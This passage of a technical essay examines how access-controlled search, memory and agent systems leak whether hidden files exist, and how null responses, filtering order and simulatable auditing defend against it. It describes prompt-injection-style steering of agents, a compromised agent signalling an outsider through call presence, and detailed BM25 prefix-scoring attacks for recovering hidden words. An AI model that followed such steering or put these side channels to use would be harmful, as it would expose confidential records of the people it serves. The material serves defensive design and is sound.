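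Requests for approval can leak too. If an agent asks the user to confirm an action only when a loop depends on a secret, as Tallam and Miller suggest, the pause also depends on the secret. Suppose Dana asks a deal-team colleague's agent which of forty companies she may invite to a trade fair. It approves 39 at once and replies "waiting for approval" for Halden. Changing its plan and suggesting that she invite somebody else would be just as revealing. The agent can avoid this by asking for approval based on the type of request and not on what it finds, so that all forty companies have to wait. But people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve, and *APPA* lists this approval fatigue as a drawback of mandatory human approvals.

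Zhao and colleagues use the term "presence channels" for cases where the choice of whether to make a call carries information. They are concerned with a compromised agent that deliberately signals to an outsider. An agent that has read x could visit a supplier's website at noon if the bid is going ahead and stay away if it isn't. A supplier that knows when to expect the visit learns one bit either way.

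An uncompromised agent can produce the same signal by doing its job. Liang, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), using a website that offered agents four references, one of which matched the user's private task. In one version, the website's owner tried to identify the matching reference only from whether certain requests arrived. The agents gave a usable signal in 95.8% of trials, and in those trials the owner identified the right reference 89.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The requests revealed the user's private task rather than a restricted record, but the result shows that the presence or absence of a request can be a fairly reliable signal.

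An agent can also confirm that a record exists by refusing to act on it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a mixture of real and invented records. The agent refuses to delete the real ones, which reveals which records are real. For example, Dana could send the deal team's agent a list of forty supposed projects and ask it to remove the mistakes.

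Zhao and colleagues propose measures against covert channels that include sending requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs and limiting the rate of calls. These restrict how much an agent can signal, but none of them hides whether a call took place. To hide that, the agent has to make the same calls whatever it has read. Liang and colleagues tested a similar defense, in which the agent downloads a fixed amount of material regardless of its private task and makes its choice locally. With this defense, their full attack's accuracy in recovering the topics of users' questions fell from 0.89 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four existing defenses for agents changed the accuracy by less than 0.03, because the requests contained no sensitive text for them to detect.

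### When existence is worth hiding

Hiding an item's existence is worth the effort only if its existence is sensitive. According to the post on jazzy.id.au, disclosing it is sometimes "no big deal", which is clearly true of a payroll file. How much a file's existence reveals depends on how much more often such a file exists when the sensitive fact is true than when it is false.

Let p be the probability Dana gives to a bid for Halden before she asks. Let a be the chance that a legal file on Halden exists if there is a bid, and b the chance that one exists if there isn't. Once she knows that the file exists, the probability of a bid becomes

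Pr(bid, given file) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose p is 2% and a is 95%. If the legal department almost never opens a file on a competitor for any other reason, so that b is 0.1%, the probability of a bid rises to 95%. If it sometimes opens one for lawsuits or patents, and b is 5%, the probability rises to 28%. If it routinely keeps a file on every competitor, b equals a and Dana's estimate stays at 2%.

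The same reasoning applies to dismissals and diagnoses. Every employee has a personnel file, so its existence reveals nothing, but few have a file called "Severance agreement", so finding one suggests a dismissal. A record at a cancer clinic strongly suggests that the patient has cancer, unlike a record at a general hospital. The legal department could protect the bid by opening a file with a similar title on all forty competitors, so that finding one no longer reveals much.

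Queensland Government's *HTTP status references* says websites should return 403 if the user is allowed to know that a restricted item exists, and 404 if not. A company following this rule needs two permissions for each item, one to read it and one to know it exists. Returning 404 is probably the better default for anything with a title that a person wrote, because people rarely consider what a title would reveal on its own. Random identifiers need less protection because nobody can guess them, although someone with an old link could still check whether the item exists.

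A company can safely use both 403 and 404 for restricted files in the same system, because a file hidden behind a 404 looks exactly like a missing one. But it should choose which code to use for a file when it creates the file. If Dana got a 403 for the Halden file last week and gets a 404 today, she can infer that somebody has either deleted it or decided it had become more sensitive.

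## What search results reveal: counts, contents and scores

Dana has to name a file to request it directly, but a search can reveal hidden files that she would never have thought to ask for. Suppose the assistant takes the five best matches for her search, removes three that she isn't allowed to read, and returns two. If she knows that it always takes five, she can work out that it removed three.

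Post-filtering leaves these gaps. A vector search always finds the five nearest items, however poor the match, so every gap in Dana's list comes from a hidden document. A gap doesn't prove the hidden document is about Halden, since that document may just be the closest thing in the index. But she can search for an invented company and compare the results.

If Dana can also choose how many results to request, she can find out where a hidden document ranks. Suppose x ranks third, behind two press cuttings. A request for two results returns two, and a request for three also returns two. She can then reword the search to see what moves x up the list. If "Halden acquisition" puts it first and "Halden lawsuit" puts it fourth, she has learned something about its contents.

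### Fifteen searches in a small company

*onewayglass*, a search tool that one developer released in August 2026, includes a very small experiment on this leak. It uses 35 synthetic documents from an invented organization and 15 searches phrased as an ordinary employee might type them. The attacker is an engineer who is allowed to read 13 of the documents. The unprotected version ranks all 35, takes the top five and removes any that the engineer is not allowed to read.

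Restricted documents left gaps in 13 of the 15 searches, and the attacker inferred the right number of hidden documents in all 15. The searches revealed the existence of 17 of the 22 documents that the engineer couldn't read, including some about redundancies and acquisition talks, although the program returned no restricted text. In total, the engineer was missing 23 results, two directors were missing 18 each, and the chief executive, who may read everything, was missing none.

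The developer then changed the program to select the readable documents before ranking them and, if fewer than five match, to fill the list with other documents the person may read.

| | Original version | Filtered first, then filled to five |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which the count revealed hidden matches | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Hidden documents revealed by the counts | 17 | 0 |
| Number of results | Differs between people | Five for all nine people tested |
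| Share of the best readable documents found | 92.3% | 100% |
| Median search time | 7.29 microseconds | 10.83 microseconds |

The results also got better, because hidden documents no longer took places that readable ones could have filled.

### Irrelevant filler

The new version met the developer's criteria for hiding the count. But the developer then examined the results it returned and found that an attacker who read them could again infer the hidden matches in 15 of 15 cases. For example, an engineer who searches for redundancy plans gets five documents, none of which mentions redundancy. The engineer can tell they are filler and concludes that the real matches are hidden.

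The developer tried to make the filler more convincing by first choosing documents that shared words with the search. This made no difference, and 69 of the 75 results were still recognizable as filler. For 11 of the 15 searches, the engineer could not read any document that shared a word with the search.

| Person | Documents they may read | Searches with any plausible filler |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 10 of 35 | 3 of 15 |
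| Engineer | 13 of 35 | 4 of 15 |
| Chief executive | 35 of 35 | 15 of 15 |

Plausible filler has to be a document on the same subject that the user is allowed to read. Users who are barred from a subject can usually read very little about it, so there is often little filler for them. A chief executive who can read everything always has filler available, but doesn't need it because no results are withheld.

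However, the second 15 out of 15 probably overstates what the engineer learns. Irrelevant results show only that no readable document matches. The engineer must also know that the company has something on the subject to conclude that a hidden document matches. Since the program filters before it ranks, it should return the same irrelevant results if the redundancy plan didn't exist, as long as hidden documents don't affect its scores. The 15 searches can't settle this, because an attacker who always assumed hidden matches would have been right 13 times. A better test would delete the restricted documents and check whether the engineer's results changed.

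If they don't change, filtering first already gives indistinguishability against the engineer, so filler adds nothing. Filler is useful against someone who can compare several people's counts but can't read the results. For example, a usage log might show that a search for "Halden" returned five documents to a lawyer and two to Dana. If every search returns five, the log no longer shows the difference.

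Filler can make an assistant's answers worse by putting irrelevant documents in the prompt, so the tool marks each filler document so that other software can ignore it. But an agent that receives these marks can count them, and hostile text could instruct it to report the number.

A small timing difference also remains. Searches with a lot of filler ran about 1.8 microseconds faster, because the program takes filler from an already sorted list and doesn't score it. The developer measured this in seven rounds of 2,000 runs on one machine. Over a network, an attacker would need a very large number of searches to detect it. Like the filler, the difference reflects how many readable documents matched, so it reveals hidden documents only to someone who already knows that more should match. To remove it, the program would have to score the same number of documents in every search.

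Filtering first adds 3.5 microseconds per search, mostly because the program checks permissions for all 35 documents instead of five. If the extra time grew in proportion to the collection, it would be about a tenth of a second for a million documents. The developer says a collection of that size would need an index divided by permission.

### How hidden documents change visible scores

A search can return the right number of readable documents and still leak through their scores. Text search engines give more weight to rare words, since someone who searches for "Halden meeting" probably cares more about "Halden". The usual measure of a word's rarity is its inverse document frequency:

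idf = log(1 + (N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)).

Here N is the number of documents in the index, df is the number that contain the word, and log is the natural logarithm. In an index of 1,000 documents, a word has an idf of about 6.50 if one document contains it and 5.99 if two do.

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two closely related search engines, score documents with a formula called BM25. BM25 multiplies each search word's idf by a factor that depends on how often the word occurs in the document and how long the document is, then adds up the results. Both engines can restrict each user to certain documents, but they compute N and df from the whole index, so hidden documents affect the scores of visible ones. Elastic's documentation page *Security limitations* acknowledges this and warns that a user could learn words that occur only in hidden documents and count how many hidden documents contain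 a given word.

Suppose Dana has heard that the bid's code name might be Kestrel, a word that appears in no document she can read. She adds two notes of equal length to the index, one containing "kestrel" and the other an invented word, "qzvorp". Then she searches for each word and compares the scores of her own notes. If no hidden document contains "kestrel", each word occurs in one document and the scores are equal. If x contains it, the df of "kestrel" is 2 and her "kestrel" note scores about 8% lower than the other.

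Espiritu and Cash credit this test to Büttcher and Clarke, who described it in 2005 and noted that it applied to Apple's Spotlight search. Wang and colleagues later showed that it was practical against several cloud services, including GitHub.

A score contains no network noise, so Dana doesn't have to average repeated measurements as she would with response times. One document is also detectable in a large index. With a million documents, the two idf values are 13.41 and 12.90, so the difference is still about 0.51. The comparison works only if the index stays almost unchanged between her two searches.

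She may not need permission to write to the index directly, since many assistants automatically index employees' emails and notes. She could even do without the notes by finding a word in one of the press cuttings that occurs there as often as "Halden" and appears in the same number of readable documents. If the cutting scores lower for "Halden" than for that word, more hidden documents contain "Halden" than the other word.

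Dana may never see the scores in her chat window, but a steered agent that receives them from its search tool could run the whole test by itself.

### From single words to whole passages

The Kestrel test can only confirm a word that Dana has already guessed. Espiritu and Cash found a way to discover unknown words using a type of search that completes a phrase as the user types. A search for "qzvorp kes" finds documents in which "qzvorp" comes just before a word starting with "kes". To score them, the engine adds the idf of "qzvorp" to the idfs of all the words in the index that start with "kes", up to 50 words by default. These can include words that occur only in hidden documents.

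The attacker adds a note containing "qzvorp" followed by a new word made of "kes" and an unusual character. A control note contains "qzvorp" followed by another invented word. Each search can match only the attacker's own note. If no other word in the index starts with "kes", the two notes get the same score. If a hidden document contains "kestrel", the first note scores higher because the sum has an extra term. On indexes that store word beginnings separately, the first note scores lower instead, which gives the attacker the same information.

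An attacker can recover whole words by starting with single letters and repeatedly extending each prefix that exists with every possible next letter. This method finds random passwords and code names as easily as ordinary words.

Some indexes also store sequences of two, three or four words to speed up suggestions. The engine treats each sequence as one word, so the same method recovers phrases. The attacker can then join overlapping phrases. For example, "we plan to acquire" and "plan to acquire Halden" share three words, which suggests the passage "we plan to acquire Halden". If the same three words have several possible continuations, the attacker has to guess.

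Espiritu and Cash tested the attack on public emails from the energy company Enron, using an index that stored sequences of up to four words.

| Hidden emails | Searches | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,024 | 12 seconds |
| 10 | 560,884 | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 5,976,118 | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 31,820,660 | 6 hours |

In every run, the attack recovered all the indexed words and sequences without error. The passages the researchers pieced together from ten emails had gaps and some wrong joins, but their general meaning was clear.

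Espiritu and Cash describe these conditions as a best case. The index was not split into parts, and nobody else changed it during the attack. On a live system, a colleague's new document could change a word's frequency between two searches and produce a wrong answer. The largest attack also had to add about 1.9 million documents to an index of 1,000 emails, which an administrator would probably notice. But Dana needs only two notes and two searches to check one code name, so neither problem protects the bid.

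Elastic told the researchers that it considered the vulnerabilities a low priority, and OpenSearch sent a basic acknowledgment. Elasticsearch does block some more direct ways of finding hidden words. When document restrictions are on, it ignores requests for search suggestions and does not list the terms in the index.

### Keeping hidden documents out of the scores

The simplest remedy is a separate index for each user, but this takes a lot of storage and computation. The engine could instead calculate N, df and the average document length from only the documents the requester may read. Another option is to take word frequencies from a public collection, so that scores don't depend on the company's files.

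Neither of these statistical fixes is enough for phrase completion. Even if the idf of "kestrel" comes from a public collection, it is still added to the sum when the word occurs in a hidden document. Espiritu and Cash therefore suggest completing phrases only with words that the requester may see. The engine could also leave idf out of phrase-completion scores. This wouldn't change the order of results in a single-phrase search, because the idf part is the same for every document.

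Even if users can't see the scores, the order of the results can reveal the same thing. Dana could search for "kestrel qzvorp" and see which of her notes comes first. To avoid a tie, she could make the Kestrel note slightly shorter, since BM25 gives shorter documents higher scores. If the Kestrel note has 10 words, the other note has 12 and the average document has 200, the difference in length raises the Kestrel note's score by less than 1% with the usual settings. A hidden document containing "kestrel" lowers it by 8%, so the Kestrel note comes first only if no hidden document contains the word.

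The repaired memory system in *Entity-Collision* may still have this weakness. It removes other agents' documents before it combines its text and vector rankings, but it still calculates word frequencies from everyone's documents. When a search contains several words, those frequencies can change both a document's text score and its position in the text ranking. The final score depends on that position, so it can change too. The developer considers the shared frequencies harmless because the final score doesn't use the text score directly. The system's tests found no change in the order of Alice's results, but they covered only three versions of Bob's documents.

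The same system had leaked through query expansion, which adds words from the first results to the search and then runs it again. Alice had four notes, including one about Apollo and one about Beta. When Bob stored 20 private documents about Apollo, the system added "Apollo" to Alice's search and her Apollo note rose one place. When Bob's documents were about Beta, her Beta note rose instead. A rule that excluded common names also leaked. "Apollo" was rare enough to use when it appeared in one of Alice's four notes, but became too common after Bob added 50 notes about it. The developer fixed both leaks by limiting query expansion and the name rule to documents that Alice may read.

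Researchers have also proposed adding random noise to scores, but attackers can average it out. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) tested a document-search service that added noise to its scores and returned only a list of the top results. The attackers tried to tell whether a target document was in the index by checking whether it appeared in the list. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one account scored 0.598 and 20 accounts working together scored 0.814. With stronger noise, 20 accounts reached only 0.611. The service could return the target document, so these figures don't apply directly to forbidden files. But a limit on each account's searches gives less protection when one person can open many accounts.

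### Vector search

The similarity between two vectors doesn't depend on what else is in the index. If a system compares Dana's query with every vector she may read and ranks the results, hidden documents can't affect the scores or the order. Vector search therefore avoids the problem with word frequencies, but only if the search is exact.

Large vector databases usually use approximate search, because comparing a query with millions of vectors is slow. A common method, HNSW, builds a network that links each vector to some of its nearest neighbors. The search starts at one vector and keeps moving to neighbors closer to the query. If the system removes hidden vectors only from the final list, they remain in the network and can still affect which readable documents the search finds.

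*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect with deleted vectors. Many databases only mark a vector as deleted and leave it in the network. The researchers indexed 1,000 Wikipedia texts, chose 50 to delete and ran 100 searches close to each one. In 95% of cases, the results differed depending on whether the vector had only been marked as deleted or had been removed. Searches took 34.8 microseconds when the vectors were still in the network and 33.3 when they weren't.

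Changes in the search path probably account for only part of the 95%. The searches were so close to the deleted vectors that a marked vector would normally take one of the top places before the system removed it, which would change the list even if the search followed the same path. A forbidden vector would leave the same kind of gap under post-filtering, so the experiment is relevant to access control. It does not show how often a forbidden vector would change results elsewhere in the index.

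Post-filtering can also make vector search almost useless. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested post-filtering on synthetic data from several customers whose vectors were very similar. The filter never let another customer's text through, but the share of correct results among the top five fell from 100% with 100 pieces of text to 0.2% with 50,000, because other customers' text filled nearly all the places. When almost every list is empty, Dana can learn little about Halden from an empty one. The leak is probably worse in a smaller or less crowded index, where gaps are unusual.

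*Securing the Agent* recommends databases that apply the filter during the search, so that the search continues until it has enough readable results. This prevents gaps in the list, but hidden vectors can still affect the search path in some databases, which pass through them to reach readable ones.

Tests that count only unauthorized text would miss such an effect. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect document-based AI systems, cites one such test, in which filtering inside the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 searches.

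Separate indexes for each role keep vectors that the role can't access out of the search. In one example from Han and colleagues, the separate indexes take 1.5 times as much storage as a single shared index.

Vector search can also leak information when someone adds a document. Like MemClaw, the system in *Entity-Collision* checked each new memory for near-duplicates. It searched all agents' memories and silently discarded the new one if it found a match. Bob could save a guess about Alice's private notes and then search for it. If the guess was missing, somebody else had already stored nearly the same thing. The repaired version compares a new memory only with memories its writer may read.

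## Standardised null responses and when a refusal leaks

A null response is one fixed reply that a system gives both when an item doesn't exist and when the requester isn't allowed to know it exists. Returning 404 for a forbidden file isn't enough to hide it, because Dana's agent receives much more than a status code.

### What has to match

| Part of the reply | Rule | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
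| Status | One code for both cases | Both replies carry 404, but a reason code next to it reads "no_such_file" in one and "filtered" in the other |
| Text | One wording, which repeats nothing except what the requester typed | Dana asks for "halden acquisition" and the reply mentions "Halden Acquisition", the stored spelling |
| Headers | Same names, values and order | The server adds a version tag only when it has found a file |
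| Length | Same number of bytes | The web server's own error page covers missing files, and the application's shorter one covers forbidden files |
| Side effects | Same visible changes | The forbidden file turns up in Dana's list of recent items |
| Later behavior | Same replies to whatever she does next | She asks for updates on the file and gets one when a lawyer edits it |

Timestamps and request numbers can still vary, as long as x doesn't affect them. The system can also keep a private record of who tried to open x, as long as Dana can't see any consequences. If a lawyer calls to ask why she was looking for a Halden file, she can infer that the file exists, even though the replies were identical.

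The safest way to build the reply is with a single function whose only input is the request. The function never receives the search result, so the reply can't contain any trace of it.

### Four premises

The argument that a null response closes existence leakage goes like this:

1. Dana gets the same reply in the absent case and the forbidden case.
2. The reply takes the same time in both.
3. She knows nothing from elsewhere that separates the two cases.
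4. The first two premises stay true however often she asks, and whatever else she asks.

Therefore, she can't find out that x exists.

Premise 1 is the easiest to test. A developer can request an unused file name, create a hidden file with that name, request it again and compare the two replies byte by byte. The test has to cover every route to the file. If the assistant hides x but the company's old document website still returns "access denied" for it, Dana can learn from the website that x exists.

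Premise 2 has failed in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In an older mode of TLS, the sender attaches an authentication tag to each message, adds padding to fill the last cipher block, and encrypts everything. The receiver decrypts the message, checks and removes the padding, and then checks the tag. In 2002, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker who can tell which check failed can work out a message's text by sending altered copies of it. As a remedy, receivers had to return the same error for both failures, which is a kind of null response. They also had to check the tag even when the padding was wrong, treating the message as if it had no padding, so that both failures would take about the same time.

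Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson got around this remedy in 2013 with an attack they called Lucky Thirteen. Checking the tag takes longer for a longer message, and the length depends on how much padding the receiver has removed. Suppose an altered message decrypts to 64 bytes, including a 20-byte tag. The receiver removes the tag and adds 13 bytes of header data, so if the padding is wrong, it computes the tag over 57 bytes. If the last two bytes form valid padding, it removes those too and computes the tag over 55. The hash function works on 64-byte blocks and needs 9 extra bytes, so 55 bytes fit in one block and 57 need two. Wrong padding therefore adds a hashing step that takes less than a microsecond.

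The TLS 1.2 standard mentioned this difference but described it as too small to exploit. From the same local network, AlFardan and Paterson needed about 8 million connections to recover one block of text, or about 8,000 per byte if they already knew one of the block's last two bytes. Paterson and Martin Albrecht later found a variant that worked against Amazon's TLS software despite its countermeasures against timing attacks.

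Dana's company starts from a worse position because the database work that separates its two cases takes far longer than one hashing step. A developer who only changes 403 to 404 fixes premise 1 but not premise 2.

Premise 3 is stronger than necessary if the reply only has to add nothing to what Dana knows. A reply that is equally likely in both cases doesn't change her estimate. If rumors have made her think a bid is 30% likely, she still thinks so after a null response. But her other knowledge can reveal a hidden file regardless of the reply. Suppose the system numbers files in order, and Dana saves one note as 48212 and another a minute later as 48214. If she asks for 48213 and gets a null response, she can infer that somebody else saved something in between. Random identifiers would prevent that inference, but nothing can hide the existence of x from her if she read it last month, before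 she left the deal team.

Premise 4 fails when the form of the refusal changes, as in a switch from 403 to 404. It can also fail under a fixed rule if that rule depends on the secret data.

### When the decision to refuse reveals the answer

Suppose the company lets Dana ask for the largest bonus in any group of employees, as long as she can't work out what any one person received. Let a, b and c be three colleagues' bonuses in thousands of dollars. She asks for the largest of the three and gets 9. Then she asks for the largest of a and b.

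If the true answer is 9, giving it to Dana is harmless, because she still can't tell whether a or b is 9. If the true answer is 7, giving it to her would show that c is 9. A program that looks at the true answer before deciding will therefore return the 9 but refuse to return the 7. Dana can work out this rule, so when she gets a refusal, she knows that a and b are both below 9 and that c is 9, which is the fact the refusal was meant to protect.

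Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing* distinguish offline auditing, which checks past answers for leaks, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each question as it arrives. Running an offline method before each answer can still leak information, because the method ignores what the requester learns from refusals.

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014), the journal version of a 2005 paper, describes a remedy called simulatable auditing. The system must decide whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which Dana already has. She could run the same procedure and predict every refusal, so a refusal can't give her new information.

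In the example, the auditor ignores the true values and considers every answer consistent with the earlier answer of 9. An answer above 9 is impossible. An answer of 9 would be harmless, but any answer below 9 would reveal c. Because at least one possible answer is harmful, the auditor refuses even if the true answer is 9. If each of the three colleagues is equally likely to have the single largest bonus, the true answer is harmless two times out of three, but the auditor still refuses to give it to Dana.

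This version protects only exact values, so Dana still learns from the first answer that nobody in the group received more than 9. Kenthapadi and colleagues also define a stricter version, which limits how far the answers can shift a requester's beliefs about any one value. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes another auditor whose refusals don't leak, for mixtures of sums, maxima, minima and deviations.

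The same test works for file access. A 403 for the Halden file fails it, because Dana can't predict that reply without knowing that the file exists. A null response passes, because Dana could predict every reply from a list of the files she may read. She gets the file if its name is on the list, and the null response otherwise.

### Refusing or lying

A user can also infer a secret from several answers that look harmless on their own. Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (2002) requires a database to protect its secrets even from users who combine its answers with what they already know. Before each answer, a program called a censor works out what the user could infer from it. If that includes a secret, the censor either refuses to answer or gives a false answer.

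Suppose the secret is that the company is bidding for Halden, and Dana may learn that there is no bid but not that there is one. A censor that refuses only when there is a bid reveals the bid. If Dana knows the policy, the censor has to refuse whether or not there is a bid. Biskup and Weibert design for a user who knows both the policy and the censor's algorithm, and require that the secret always appear possibly false to that user.

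A lying censor can answer "no" in both cases, but it then has to keep its lies consistent. If Dana asks about each of forty competitors and gets "no" each time, she can then ask whether the company is bidding for any of the forty. A truthful "yes" would expose one of the earlier answers as a lie. The censor therefore has to answer "no" to that question too, and lie in response to many others that don't name Halden.

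Combining lying and refusal can give more truthful answers than either method alone. The censor tells the truth when that is harmless, lies when only the truth would reveal a secret, and refuses when both "yes" and "no" would reveal one. Suppose Dana already knows that the company is bidding for either Halden or Alba, and both bids are secret. If she asks about Halden, "yes" reveals the Halden bid and "no" reveals the Alba bid, so the censor refuses. The refusal is safe because it doesn't depend on which answer is true.

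AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes an extension of controlled query evaluation that has richer rules about what to protect and still aims to give as many answers as possible.

A company assistant should avoid lying, because people and agents act on its answers. Careful wording can keep a null response truthful. "Nothing available to you has that name" is true whether the file is missing or forbidden, while "There is no such file" is false if the file is forbidden.

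### Neither confirm nor deny

Public-records law also has a null response. In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to know whether a public authority holds some information and a separate right to receive it. According to *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, an authority can reply that it neither confirms nor denies holding the information if even a yes or no would disclose something exempt. The Greater London Authority gave this reply when asked whether the mayor had an official car, because the answer could have helped an attacker.

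An authority can refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a record even when it holds none, and the reply works only if it does so. Otherwise, a tribunal noted in 2012, "there would be little point in it", since the reply would amount to an admission. The Crown Prosecution Service gives this reply whenever anyone asks about an extradition before the arrest. If it answered "no" to everyone except people wanted by another country, those people would know to leave.

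The Isle of Man Government's *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2017) gives the example of an authority that first answers "not held" and later refuses to confirm or deny, which suggests that it has since obtained the record. The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* requires the same reply to every request for a certain type of information, whether or not the authority has it.

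For many exemptions, an authority that won't say whether it holds a record must show that the public interest favors silence. In 2016, the UK's Upper Tribunal rejected a Cabinet Office refusal based on the harm of publishing what ministers discussed. The Cabinet Office should have considered only the harm of saying whether they had discussed the topic. The ICO warns that arguments based on a record's contents can themselves reveal that it exists. For much the same reason, simulatable auditing does not use the true answer to decide whether to refuse a query.

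Unlike "not found", this reply is openly a refusal, and it covers a chosen class of questions. Dana's company could have its assistant tell everyone outside the deal teams that it neither confirms nor denies having files on acquisitions, and that questions should go to the legal department. Dana would get that reply for all forty competitors, and an honest colleague would know whom to ask. But somebody has to define the class in advance, which a null response doesn't require, and make it broad enough, since a policy that covered only Halden would reveal the bid.

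Both methods are still useful when rumors are circulating. In 2021, the Upper Tribunal let London's police neither confirm nor deny holding records on a far-right party, even though former officers had appeared in a television documentary and discussed infiltrating it. The tribunal held that official confirmation would be a different basis for conclusions than an unconfirmed report. Even if a newspaper speculated about Halden, a 403 would give Dana far more reliable information to trade on.

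### Null handles in an agent's memory

A null response must continue to reveal nothing through everything the agent does next. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) describes an agent memory that meets this requirement, though its main purpose is to protect the agent from planted instructions. All text from web pages and tools goes into an untrusted store, which a second model without tools can search. The main agent receives only a handle, a label such as h3 that stands for text it can't read. If it tries to use the handle, for example as the body of an email, a gate shows the exact text to the user or a checking model for approval.

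A search returns a handle even if it finds nothing or crashes, and so does an attempt to read an unused memory number. Handle numbers depend only on the agent's own operations, so the third handle is h3 whatever the store contains. If the agent passes an empty handle to a tool, the user sees that there is no value, and the agent receives the same rejection as if the user had said no. Deleting a memory produces the same acknowledgment whether or not the memory existed.

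Jiang and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for this design. Take two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same trusted memories, the same typed input, the same random choices and the same order of events. The untrusted memories may differ in any way. Let DT be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and let B be everything the agent did and received. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

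The proof compares two runs one step at a time. Every reply to the agent is a fixed token, a handle whose number the agent could have predicted, a decision from the gate, or text from trusted memory. If the gate's record is the same in both runs, these replies are also the same, so the agent takes the same next step. Hidden memories can therefore affect the agent only by changing something the gate displays.

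The theorem assumes that a memory's trust label depends only on its source, that stored memories never change, and that the gate displays exactly the text the tool will receive. The proof checker Lean has verified the core of the system for a single user. Some extensions, such as the full treatment of batch operations, have only a written proof.

The theorem does not cover timing or whether a run finishes. The second model searches by repeatedly writing and running code, so an empty search could easily take longer than a successful one. An agent with a clock might then tell a null handle from a real one, just as the Lucky Thirteen attackers used timing to tell two identical errors apart.

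PerMIT also hides memories from the agent but not from its user. It could stop a hostile email from steering Dana's agent into reporting whether a memory exists. But if x were in the store, the gate could still show Dana the text of x. To protect x from her, the company would have to apply the same rules to everything she sees.

### What honest users lose

A null response hides whether a request was refused or found nothing, even from people with good reasons to know. In one of PerMIT's tests with harmless requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as its own checker and wrongly rejected 14 of 107 values. An agent that gets a null response for such a rejection can't distinguish it from an empty search, so it can't tell whether to search again, try a different tool or give up.

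A new lawyer on the deal team who is waiting for permission to read x has the same difficulty. An access-request form can help if it accepts any file name and always returns the same acknowledgment. If the file exists, the system forwards the request to its owner. If nobody has approved the request after two days, the system sends a standard refusal, whether the owner said no or the file never existed. The lawyer can then get access if a colleague approves, and Dana can't learn which files exist by submitting the form forty times.

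Agents create a further problem when they treat a null response as proof of absence. Suppose the sales team wants to sign a marketing partnership with Halden and asks Dana's agent whether the company has any conflicting plans. The agent finds nothing it can read and reports that there are none. A 403 would have prompted somebody to call the legal department. An agent that cleans up an internal website might do more lasting damage by treating every link to x as broken and deleting it.

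Wording such as "Nothing available to you has that name" makes the uncertainty explicit, but an agent may still drop it from its summary. When a false "no" would do serious harm, the company shouldn't rely on a search run with the requester's permissions. It could require the legal department to review every partnership with a competitor, so that a review reveals nothing about Halden.

### What the agent protocols require

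The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Its *Resources* specification (2026) requires a server to return an error when a resource doesn't exist. The server must not return an empty result, because the client couldn't tell a missing file from an empty one. The specification recommends checking permissions, but neither it nor the official MCP draft has a rule about hiding forbidden resources. A server can therefore comply whether or not it returns the same error for a forbidden resource as for a missing one.

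The Model Context Protocol proposal *Resource not found error*, which standardized the code for this error, found four different codes in eight software kits. It lists its security implications as "None". That is fair for a change of code number, but it leaves each developer to notice that forbidden files need the same code as missing ones.

MCP lets a server list only the resources that the caller's permissions allow. Its other features need the same filter. A client can subscribe to updates on a resource by giving its address, and a server can complete parts of an address as the user types. If Dana's agent could subscribe to x, it would get a message whenever the legal department edited the file. If it could type "hal" and receive "halden-acquisition", it would learn the name without having to guess it.

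When a token lacks a permission, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends a 403 that names the missing permissions so that the client can request them. The server may use the details of the request to determine which permissions are missing. Naming "files:read" in the error reveals nothing about any particular file, but naming "deal-team:halden" confirms the Halden bid.

Informative errors are useful because models can use them to correct their own mistakes. The tool specification in Model Context Protocol (2025) describes errors with "actionable feedback" for this purpose. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* expects such feedback to raise the share of tasks that agents complete without help. But in the official Model Context Protocol kit for TypeScript, if a tool's code throws an exception, the model reads the exception's message.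 A database error that names a forbidden table would reach Dana's agent unless the developer caught it first.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for agents that assign work to one another, has stricter rules. Agentic AI Foundation describes A2A's basic unit, the task, as work with its own identifier, state and history. A copy of the specification published by General Intelligence Systems forbids servers to reveal that a resource exists to a client without access, and advises them not to distinguish "does not exist" from "not authorized". Yet one of its examples for a 403 error is an attempt to open another user's task. A server that followed this example, and returned 404 for identifiers that match no task, would reveal which tasks exist. The example is probably an oversight, because the specification defines "not found" to include tasks that the client can't access.

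According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), A2A also requires the access check to come before any query that might leak a resource's existence. This is difficult to follow literally, because the server has to find a task before it can see who owns it, but the server can satisfy the rule by searching only the caller's own tasks. A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authority it lacks. Like any other approval request, this pause can leak information if it depends on a secret.

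Informative errors and concealment conflict less than this suggests, because most useful errors don't depend on hidden data. A server can do its checks in the following order:

1. Check the format of the request. An error can explain exactly which date or field is wrong, because the requester supplied it.
2. Check whether the requester may perform this type of operation at all. An error can name the missing permission, since it would be the same for every file.
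3. Search only the items that the requester may read.
4. If the search finds nothing, give the null response.

With this order, the system only has to withhold that a particular file exists and needs a particular permission, but that is what the new lawyer on the deal team most needs to know.

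## Refusals written by language models

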